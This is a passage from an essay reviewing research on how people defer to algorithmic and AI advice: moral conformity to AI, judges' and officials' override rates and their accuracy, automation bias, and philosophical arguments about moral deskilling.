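A strong feeling of responsibility does not prove that someone is thinking independently. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 165 people in Russia answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Some joined a video call with six other people and answered after hearing four of them. Others first heard answers from a supposed AI, with or without a sentence or two of reasons. The six people were actors and the AI was a set of recordings. On most of the dilemmas, both gave answers contrary to what most participants would normally say.

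The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the group did, while the AI that gave only answers had significantly less influence. The scores are hard to interpret because the researchers took their baseline from the control group but counted closeness to it as conformity. Comparing what participants said aloud with what they wrote down is simpler and more telling. When participants were with other people, 56% of their spoken answers differed from their written ones, so they often voiced agreement they didn't privately hold. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% differed.

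Venerina and colleagues did not measure felt responsibility, but they interviewed some participants about whose decision it had been. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons agreed that it knew more about morality than they did, but said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". The researchers connect this with a 2023 study by Krügel and others, in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them. Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, found that AI advice changed moral choices about as much as human advice did.

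This weakens the link between feeling responsible and using a machine as a crutch. Critics describe a doctor who thinks "the computer decided", but a doctor who adopts the computer's moral judgement and believes it was her own may be harder to help, because she has no reason to check it. People also change their minds for good reasons, and when a sound argument persuades them, the conclusion is their own. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases because it measured whether people agreed with the AI, not how well they had considered its reasons.

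### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies mostly answer different questions.

| Study | Comparison | Choice | Who judged whom | At stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Split-Second Decisions* | AI support or none | Real | Themselves | Simulated bombing | Less responsible with AI |
| Faas and colleagues | One to six options | Nominal with one option | Themselves | Simulated crash | Less responsible only with one option |
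| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI or human teammate | None, as participants only read a story | Themselves and others | Nothing | Larger human share with AI |
| Leib and colleagues | AI, human or no adviser | Real | Others | Small sums of money | Same punishment for following an AI or a human |
| Venerina and colleagues | AI, human group or neither | Real | Themselves, in interviews | Nothing | Some swayed by AI still felt that the choice was theirs |

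Only *Split-Second Decisions* compares how responsible people feel for their own decisions with and without a machine, and its result supports the critics. The lending studies don't contradict it, because a person advised by a machine can feel less responsible than she would alone but more responsible than she would with a colleague. Which comparison matters depends on what the machine replaces. The critics' comparison applies if a hospital gives a score to a doctor who used to decide alone. But if the score replaces a second doctor's opinion, the first doctor may feel more responsible than before.

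In the repeated discrimination study, people also held themselves less responsible than they held others in the same position. They gave another employee who worked with an AI 64.1 points for responsibility, but gave themselves only 55.6. A user and her critics may therefore disagree about her responsibility even if they agree on the facts. But the gap was slightly larger, at 9.8 points, when the teammate was human, so the AI does not seem to have caused it.

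### Judges and surgeons

Most of these participants were members of the public with no duty to anyone in the story. Professionals with such duties tend to say they remain responsible. A physician in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026) said, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) took the same view, even of systems they did not fully control. *Building a house without foundations?* reports interviews with intensive-care clinicians in 24 countries. Most saw no great problem if AI was just another tool, but many thought responsibility would become very unclear if AI changed a patient's care independently.

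These statements are mostly about who *is* responsible, and doctors know what answer is expected of them. They sound less certain when they talk about how responsible they feel. Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), firmly rejected handing responsibility to AI, but some admitted that its recommendations could subtly affect their own sense of responsibility. *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (2025) records a worry that future doctors will feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI.

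Surveys of clinicians have not settled this question. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked 68 German clinicians to assess imagined cases involving AI. Their responsibility ratings averaged 4.33 out of 5, with no significant difference between intensive care, emergency triage and cancer treatment. But answers to the three responsibility questions were not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.35, and researchers usually want it above 0.7). Nobody assessed a case without AI, so the study does not show whether AI raised or lowered the ratings.

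Researchers can use a story about a bank to learn how people think responsibility should be divided, but reading it doesn't put anyone in the position of a surgeon whose patient agreed to let her, in particular, operate, and who will have to face the family if he dies. Her training and licence probably make her feel more responsible than a volunteer would. Repetition may make professionals feel less responsible, since a judge may see thousands of risk scores, while the volunteers in the drone study saw ten flights. Without a long study of working professionals, it is hard to say even whether the lay results are too high or too low for professionals.

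Self-reports are another weakness, because the answer might embarrass people. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) describes an indirect measure from psychology called intentional binding. People judge the time between an action and its effect to be shorter when they acted voluntarily than when something moved their body for them, so the judged interval suggests how much control they felt. But feeling in control of a button press is very different from feeling responsible for a prison sentence.

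When people are asked about responsibility may matter most. The drone study asked after a crash, and the lending studies asked after an audit had found a mistake. Critics are more worried about what a professional feels before she decides, when a sense of responsibility might make her check the machine's advice. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with 96 licensed physicians. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were much worse at judging how likely their diagnoses were to be right than physicians who read no such statement. However, the researchers did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

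Asking judges how responsible they feel only after a mistake comes to light would miss many of the mistakes that matter. A judge may hear about it if a defendant she released is arrested again, but if she keeps one in jail because of a high risk score, she will almost never learn that he would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers would have to question her on the day of the decision, in some cases where she had seen a score and others where she had not.

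## How often professionals override the machine, and whether their overrides help

If the critics' slippery slope is real, we would expect professionals to follow the machine in nearly every case, and more closely each year. Some courts and agencies, mostly American, have kept records that we can use to test this. Their tools are usually much simpler than the diagnostic system Microsoft tested in 2026. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most scores now in use are calculated with old statistical methods from a handful of facts such as age and criminal history.

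### Where overrides are common

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. For defendants with a low or moderate score, state law made release without money bail the default, but judges could decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overrode this default about two-thirds of the time, releasing only 37% of these defendants without money bail. The release rate for this group would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, but it rose by four.

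Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing statewide in 2002, hoping to keep the least risky quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, but the recommendations still influenced sentences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation with otherwise very similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

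Judges also differ greatly in how often they follow recommendations to release defendants. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) report that 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Half of this variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges.

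Doctors override drug-safety alerts, which warn them about a prescription they are writing, even more often. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. The paper argues that an override is valuable information because a clinician has weighed the advice against what she knows about the patient. That must be true of some overrides, but a doctor who dismisses 96 of 100 alerts is probably clicking most of them away unread, which takes no more thought than obeying them.

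### Where overrides are rare

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people it may deport, gives its officers a program that recommends whether to detain someone. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that officers almost never overrode recommendations to detain but overrode well over half of the recommendations to release. The officers seem to have preferred detention and followed the program when its recommendation matched that preference. If they had been using the program to avoid deciding, they would have followed both kinds of recommendation.

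On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention or referral to a supervisor. It soon recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and the share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE's New York office had departed from the program's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017.

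This is the closest case in the field data to what critics fear, because an agency changed its policy by changing its software and the staff complied. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to supervisors, which probably explains much of the difference.

Spanish police also rarely override VioGén, a system introduced in 2007 that rates the risk of further violence by a partner or former partner. Officials told the *New York Times* in 2024 that officers accept its rating about 95% of the time.

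| Tool | Who decides | Advice | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail score, mandatory from 2011 | Judges | Release without money bail | About 63% (median judge) |
| Virginia sentencing score, statewide from 2002 | Judges | Divert from prison or jail | About 60% (median judge) |
| Hospital drug-safety alerts, various dates | Clinicians | Reconsider a prescription | 46% to 96% |
| ICE program, before June 2017 | Officers | Release | Well over half |
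| ICE program, before June 2017 | Officers | Detain | Almost none |
| VioGén, from 2007 | Police | Risk rating | About 5% |

### Change over time

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia seemed to rely on risk scores less over time, not more as critics had predicted. In Kentucky, the small rise in releases disappeared within a couple of years, and the release rate fell below its pre-reform level. Stevenson and Doleac take the apparent decline in Virginia as a sign that judges there did not find the score useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research so far does not suggest over-reliance among judges, though they call for more long-run studies.

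Vice reports that ICE officers overrode nearly 22% of the program's decisions in its first year, but only 7.6% after ICE altered the program in 2014. Officers could have become more deferential, or the new version may have agreed with them more often, which would lower the rate even if officers' own judgment hadn't changed. Koulish and Calvo (2019) report in *The Human Factor* that officers' written disagreements between 2012 and 2016 depended partly on how many cases their centre was handling and how risky those cases were. A falling override rate is good evidence of growing deference only if the tool and the cases have stayed much the same.

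### When the machine is wrong

Following the machine most of the time does little harm if people notice when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether call screeners notice. The screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records. The fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low.

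De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the others. The investigations led social workers to open a case for more than half of the families in the first group but only 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners chose well.

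The county labelled the highest-scoring cases "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They still closed 34% of these cases without investigating, including 43% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. Among lower-scoring cases, screeners were much better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high.

This is encouraging, but the screeners had advantages that many professionals lack. They had heard the call, they could open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. They were also catching faulty inputs, which is easier than catching a wrong prediction based on correct inputs.

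Clinicians have done worse in experiments on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

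A radiologist looks at the same image as the machine, whereas the screeners got separate information from the phone call. The kind of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from work such as flying and diagnosis, where people could in principle find the right answer. Most evidence of the opposite tendency, ignoring algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, comes from forecasts of what people will do. This pattern fits the judges and the radiologists fairly well, but not the immigration officers.

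Human checking can also fail where it would be most useful. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A professional overrides it in 100 cases. Because there are only two answers, each override either corrects an error or spoils a right answer, and the number of right answers at the end is

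900 + errors corrected − right answers spoiled.

| How well the professional chooses the 100 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Three times better than random | 30 | 70 | 860 |
| Six times better than random | 60 | 40 | 920 |

The override rate is 10% in every row. With no overrides, 900 answers would be right, so the professional helps only if more than half of her overrides correct an error. In the second row, she is clearly able to spot the machine's mistakes, but she still makes the results worse. The more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for her to improve the results, because there are fewer errors to find.

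This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that all 100 cases are recommendations to withdraw life support, that 10 of them are wrong, and that wrongly stopping is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing. A doctor who overrides all 100 prevents 10 of the worse errors and causes 90 of the lesser ones, so she does as well as the machine without any skill. If she has even a little skill at choosing which ones to override, she does better.

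Professionals who often agree with a tool aren't necessarily deferring to it. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), judges saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly selected set of bail hearings. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when they saw it and 30.1% when they didn't. Judges therefore agreed with the tool about 70% of the time without knowing what it recommended, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points.

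### Testing the overrides of bail judges

To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) worked this out for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, in which the judges saw a points-based risk score and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

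A judge might override the algorithm because she predicts misconduct differently, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

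The comparison includes some defendants whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows what they would have done if freed. The researchers filled this gap in three steps.

1. They used the fact that the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so that judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. Differences in their results therefore came mostly from the judges.
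2. They took all the defendants below a given risk score. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group she released against the rate of misconduct among those she released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so their figures had almost no gaps. The researchers drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate of misconduct if the whole group had gone free.
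3. They repeated this for other risk scores, until they had an estimate for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better, with a standard error of about 6 points. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

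They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This finding is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on the small difference between the 15.9% misconduct rate among people the judges released and the estimated 14.7% rate if they had released everyone. Taken literally, these figures imply a rate of about 9% among the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail, which would mean judges were detaining the safer people. But a one-point error in the 14.7% estimate would move the rate for detained defendants to about 3% or 15%, depending on the direction of the error.

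### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Angelova and colleagues compared a "high-skill" group, defined more loosely than the best 10%, with everyone else, because the results for individual judges were noisy. Years of experience made no clear difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group, but former police officers were less likely to be in it.

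The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or flagged by court staff as a threat to others, although these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and less on demographic facts such as race.

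The weaker judges also overreacted to other cases. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such change.

These judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore a good test of how well judges read a file, but a weaker guide to overrides by doctors who have examined their patients. Still, Angelova and colleagues cite similar results in other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. The paper also cites one contrary study, in which doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines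 on medicines less than other people did, perhaps because they knew more.

In Dane County, seeing the tool's advice did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them less accurate, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, including a cutoff harsher than the judges' own. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Angelova and colleagues, who removed the effect of the cutoff by holding the release rate fixed. A judge can be worse than a tool at ranking defendants by risk and still improve on its recommendations by correcting a badly chosen cutoff.

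### Whether a poor record weakens the duty to override

If nine out of ten judges do worse when they override, a judge who does not know which group she is in should expect her own overrides to do harm. She probably cannot find out, because the estimates for individual judges are unreliable and she never learns what the people she detained would have done. That is a good reason to defer more often on purely predictive questions. It also means that overriding is not in itself a sign of responsibility. A judge who detains someone for having an out-of-state address is relying on a poor rule of thumb and takes no more care than a judge who follows the score.

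Some overrides help even when overriding does harm on average. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the professional who corrected 30 errors and introduced 70 would do better never to override, but she would then lose the 30 corrections. The bail study supports a narrower duty to override a prediction when she knows a specific fact that the algorithm lacks and that predicts the outcome, such as a credible threat against a witness. Unease about the defendant, or a shocking case the day before, is not a reason to override.

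Courts can help judges meet this duty. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to miss court or commit crimes, and adding the better judges' information to the algorithm. A ban on overrides would hide the algorithm's false alarms, just as always following the Riyadh program would have hidden its wrong predictions of death.

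### Values other than risk

Angelova and colleagues could evaluate bail decisions by misconduct because the law in that city lets bail judges consider only that. They also checked whether the weaker judges did worse because they focused on preventing the most serious crimes. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Even so, their method leaves out the largest value judgement in bail, how many people to detain. A judge who releases 95% of defendants and one who releases 70% can score equally well, although they disagree about how much risk justifies jailing someone before trial. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who often followed their tool's advice released more than three times as many people as those who rarely did, with no difference in reoffending. If that holds generally, many of the stricter judges' overrides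 jail people without making anyone safer. The measure of misconduct is also flawed because new arrests depend partly on where the police are looking.

In sentencing, judges may legitimately consider more than risk. Virginia's risk score counted youth against offenders because young people are more likely to reoffend. Judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia introduced the score, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. If a study counted only reoffending, much of this leniency would look like a mistake, even if the judges accepted the predictions and disagreed only about the punishment.

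Some of the judges' other reasons for overriding the score were probably much worse. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score. An override rate doesn't show whether a judge acted from mercy or prejudice, so a judge who departs from the advice because of her values should have to state them.

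## Does long reliance weaken moral judgement?

A judge who departs from a risk score because of her values must be able to weigh the case without it. Some critics worry that this ability will waste away after years of relying on a machine, as a leg muscle can when someone relies on a crutch. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that automated warfare could cause this loss in soldiers, which she called moral deskilling. In 2015 she extended the argument to other technologies, such as care robots.

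### Practice and feedback

Vallor follows Aristotle in thinking that people become honest by practising honesty. At first they need guidance from someone who is already honest, and in time they learn whom to tell the truth, when and how. She thinks soldiers learn to use force ethically in much the same way. To become expert, they have to make decisions about force repeatedly, learn from their mistakes, and be corrected by people who already make them well. If machines take over these decisions, soldiers lose the practice, and eventually nobody is left who could correct them.

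According to Vallor, a human supervisor does not solve this problem. Someone who has a fraction of a second to veto a strike, or hundreds of drones to watch, exercises a much narrower skill than someone who decides whether to fire. A supervisor could overrule the machine with authority only if she had made many decisions about whether to fire herself. Vallor also doubts that simulators could replace real practice, because they lack its moral gravity.

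She would regret the loss even if the machines decided better than people, much as people regret the decline of a handicraft. Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal, adds two practical reasons for concern. People learn to handle hard cases by working through easy ones, so a machine that handles the easy ones leaves them unprepared for the hard ones it cannot. Moral norms also change, while a system trained on past decisions reproduces past values, so someone must be able to tell when it needs updating.

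Decision support takes away less practice than the weapons Vallor mainly discusses, because the user still makes every decision. A doctor who thinks a case through before reading the score loses no practice. The argument that reliance weakens judgement therefore depends on the earlier premise that busy staff stop checking advice they trust. The frequent overrides in Kentucky and Virginia suggest that many judges there were still checking the advice.

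The argument also assumes that people got useful feedback before they relied on machines, but a doctor who withdraws treatment too early hardly ever does. Angelova and colleagues found no clear evidence that experience made the bail judges they studied better at prediction, and moral mistakes are usually even harder to notice than mistaken predictions. In jobs where practice never taught people much, they have less skill to lose by relying on machines.

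Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that moral skill doesn't come mainly from the job. One of Vallor's examples of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a boy scout and active in his church. Most modern soldiers also see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what military institutions can do.

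This objection works well against the idea that soldiers would forget right from wrong, but less well for the specialised part of moral skill. A kind upbringing will help an intensive-care doctor be patient with a frightened family, but it won't teach her how long to wait for a slow recovery before continued treatment becomes cruel. If reliance on machines weakens anything, it is probably this kind of judgement, which people can hardly practise outside the job.

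### Acting on a moral answer one does not understand

Losing the skill may matter even if the machine always gives the right answer. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Hardly anyone minds depending on the map app, but Howell thinks there is something wrong with depending on the moral app, even if its answers are true.

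Howell thinks it is usually fine to rely on someone else for the facts behind a moral decision. A doctor who uses a mortality prediction is doing this. He is somewhat troubled when people let an adviser work out what their own values imply, especially if they cannot see how the adviser did it. A kidney surgeon who consults a model of his own past choices is relying on an adviser in this way. Howell is most troubled when people adopt a new value because an adviser told them to. A doctor who follows a recommendation with a hidden threshold may be doing this unknowingly.

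In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills gives the best-known account of what is missing, which she restates in *Moral Testimony* (2013). Someone who only trusts an adviser may know that an action is right, but lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. A person with that understanding can follow an explanation of why the action is right and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases where the details differ.

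Suppose a program tells a doctor to respect a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion. If she understands why, she can work out what to do when the next patient refuses while delirious, but if she has only taken the program's word, she has to ask again. Hills thinks people usually cannot acquire these abilities by being told the answer and have to develop them through practice, which supports Vallor's argument.

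Hills also thinks understanding affects the worth of an action. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Kuflik thought a crossword loses its point if a program solves it, and Hills's argument suggests the same is partly true of moral judgement. But she allows that people whose own judgement is poor may do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

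*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people rely on moral advice all the time and are often right to. In one of Sliwa's cases, a girl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. She knows that she is likely to make excuses for her friends, so she asks someone else. If she kept deliberating after getting the advice, she might only argue herself out of it. Sliwa adds that advice can improve a person's judgement. A trainee learns to read X-rays partly by asking a supervisor about the difficult ones, and people may learn to recognise unfairness in the same way.

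When relying on moral advice does seem wrong, Sliwa attributes the problem to something other than the reliance itself. The person may be shockingly ignorant, like a man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit. The question may be so controversial that no adviser is reliable. Or the person may want someone to blame, like a woman who always asks her mother what to do and then holds her responsible when it goes badly. This last case is very close to a moral crutch, and Sliwa thinks the fault lies in the woman's motive.

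Sliwa's reply works well against a general ban on moral advice, but it does little to justify a doctor's reliance on a machine about when to withdraw treatment. Clinicians disagree widely about this, so by her own test the doctor cannot assume that any one adviser is right.

The philosopher David Enoch goes further than Sliwa in *Moral Deference*. People have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, he argues, so morality sometimes requires them to defer to an expert. If that is the main consideration, a loss of skill matters because of the mistakes it leads to later. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of ethical cases correctly on her own and 90% with an adviser, but only 70% on her own after years of reliance. If she has to work without the adviser in a share u of her cases, her overall success rate is

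0.9 × (1 − u) + 0.7 × u = 0.9 − 0.2u.

This is better than 80% as long as she has the adviser at least half the time. On these invented figures, even a serious loss of skill would be worth accepting. But the 90% may depend on the doctor catching some of the adviser's mistakes, and if so, it would fall along with her skill.

### Cadets with a moral adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets, with an average age of 19, who worked with an assistant for three months rather than the usual hour in a laboratory. The cadets took part in command exercises as part of a course. The researchers randomly gave 41 of them a talking humanoid robot as an assistant and the other 21 a human. Both kinds of assistant helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

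At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to the reverse, which would kill about 4 million. Each cadet first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

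After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers: 20 of those with a robot (49%) and 10 of those with a human (48%). On a scale from 1 (save all the civilians) to 5 (save all the soldiers), the median answer moved from 2 to 3. After the second recommendation, the median returned to 2, and 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. Just over half of the 30 ended up back at their original answer. Across the whole group, about a third finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one cadet finished less protective.

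The cadets' explanations changed too. Among those with a robot, the share who gave minimising total deaths as a reason fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Very few said they were simply following the assistant, and one wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness."

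Hills counts the ability to explain a judgement in one's own words as part of understanding it. These cadets could do that, but many of their explanations seem to have followed whichever advice they had just read. A more charitable reading is that each recommendation reminded them of something important. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, partly because everyone received the two recommendations in the same order.

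The study by Tossell and colleagues is evidence that a familiar machine can influence moral choices about as much as a familiar human can. It is not evidence that the cadets lost skill in moral judgement, because the researchers did not test their judgement before their three months with an assistant and had no group without one. The assistants helped with operational tasks during those months, so the cadets had not been handing over moral decisions they would otherwise have practised making.

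### Endoscopists without their AI

The closest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to spot these growths. Because of a trial, the system was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

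| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

If the doctors had kept up their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the detection rate runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the fall is quite uncertain. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detection were still about 31% lower. They could not rule out other differences between the two periods as a cause. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

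These doctors may have been looking less carefully rather than losing their skill. A letter to the journal cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors using such systems moved their eyes less, as if waiting for the machine to mark something. Such a quick loss of skill would be surprising, since all 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they had 28 years of experience on average. Even after the system arrived, they did nearly half of their examinations without it.

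van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other parts of the examination, which is dangerous only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

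In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a source of hypotheses. They also note that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials, but that some of this gain may have come from doctors in the unaided groups getting worse. A colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues points the opposite way, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls it a reassuring signal.

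Even a confirmed fall in detection rates would be evidence about perceptual skill, not moral judgement. Spotting a growth takes attention, and a laboratory can check whether the doctor was right. Deciding whether a frail patient should have the growth removed involves weighing what matters to that patient. People might keep that ability for longer because they also use it outside work, but its loss might be harder to notice because no detection rate would fall.

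### Advisers that ask questions

Reliance might also strengthen moral judgement if the machine prompted users to reason for themselves. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which would question a user about a moral decision instead of making it for her. Reflection machines apply a similar idea to human oversight. Users of either would keep getting the practice that Vallor thinks they need.

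Such an assistant could base its questions on Hills's list of abilities. It could ask a doctor to explain in her own words why she wants to stop treatment, then change one fact about the patient and ask whether she would still stop. It could also withhold its own recommendation until she has given hers, as a good supervisor does with a trainee reading an X-ray. Vallor herself suggested using AI to show soldiers how well their habits match the norms of their profession, and Tossell and colleagues recommend advisers that encourage reflection and present competing values side by side.

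But questions can steer people too. An assistant that asks only about the patient's suffering will probably lead to different decisions than one that asks only about the chance of recovery, and the doctor may be more confident in a conclusion she thinks she reached alone. Answering questions also takes time, which the kidney surgeon at three in the morning doesn't have.

A hospital could limit the questions to quieter hours and a sample of cases. Under the Australian proposal, systems would prompt people for their judgement on a random selection of decisions, so that they stay in practice without losing most of the systems' benefit. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, points to airline pilots, who use the autopilot for the dull parts of a flight but handle take-offs and landings themselves. In intensive care, that would mean software handles routine predictions while doctors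 work through decisions about stopping treatment themselves.

### A study that could settle the question

The Australian National University proposal argues that the technology is moving too fast to wait for a long study, and suggests a laboratory test instead. People would make moral decisions with no, partial or full automation, and then get a chance to cheat. The test would be quick, but cheating mostly shows whether people are willing to do what they know is right. A doctor could remain honest and still become worse at judging when to stop treatment.

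A better test would follow intensive-care doctors for several years, including trainees, who have the most left to learn. Researchers would randomly assign each hospital to one of three arrangements. Doctors would either see a recommendation straight away, record their own decision and reasons before seeing it, or see predictions but no recommendations.

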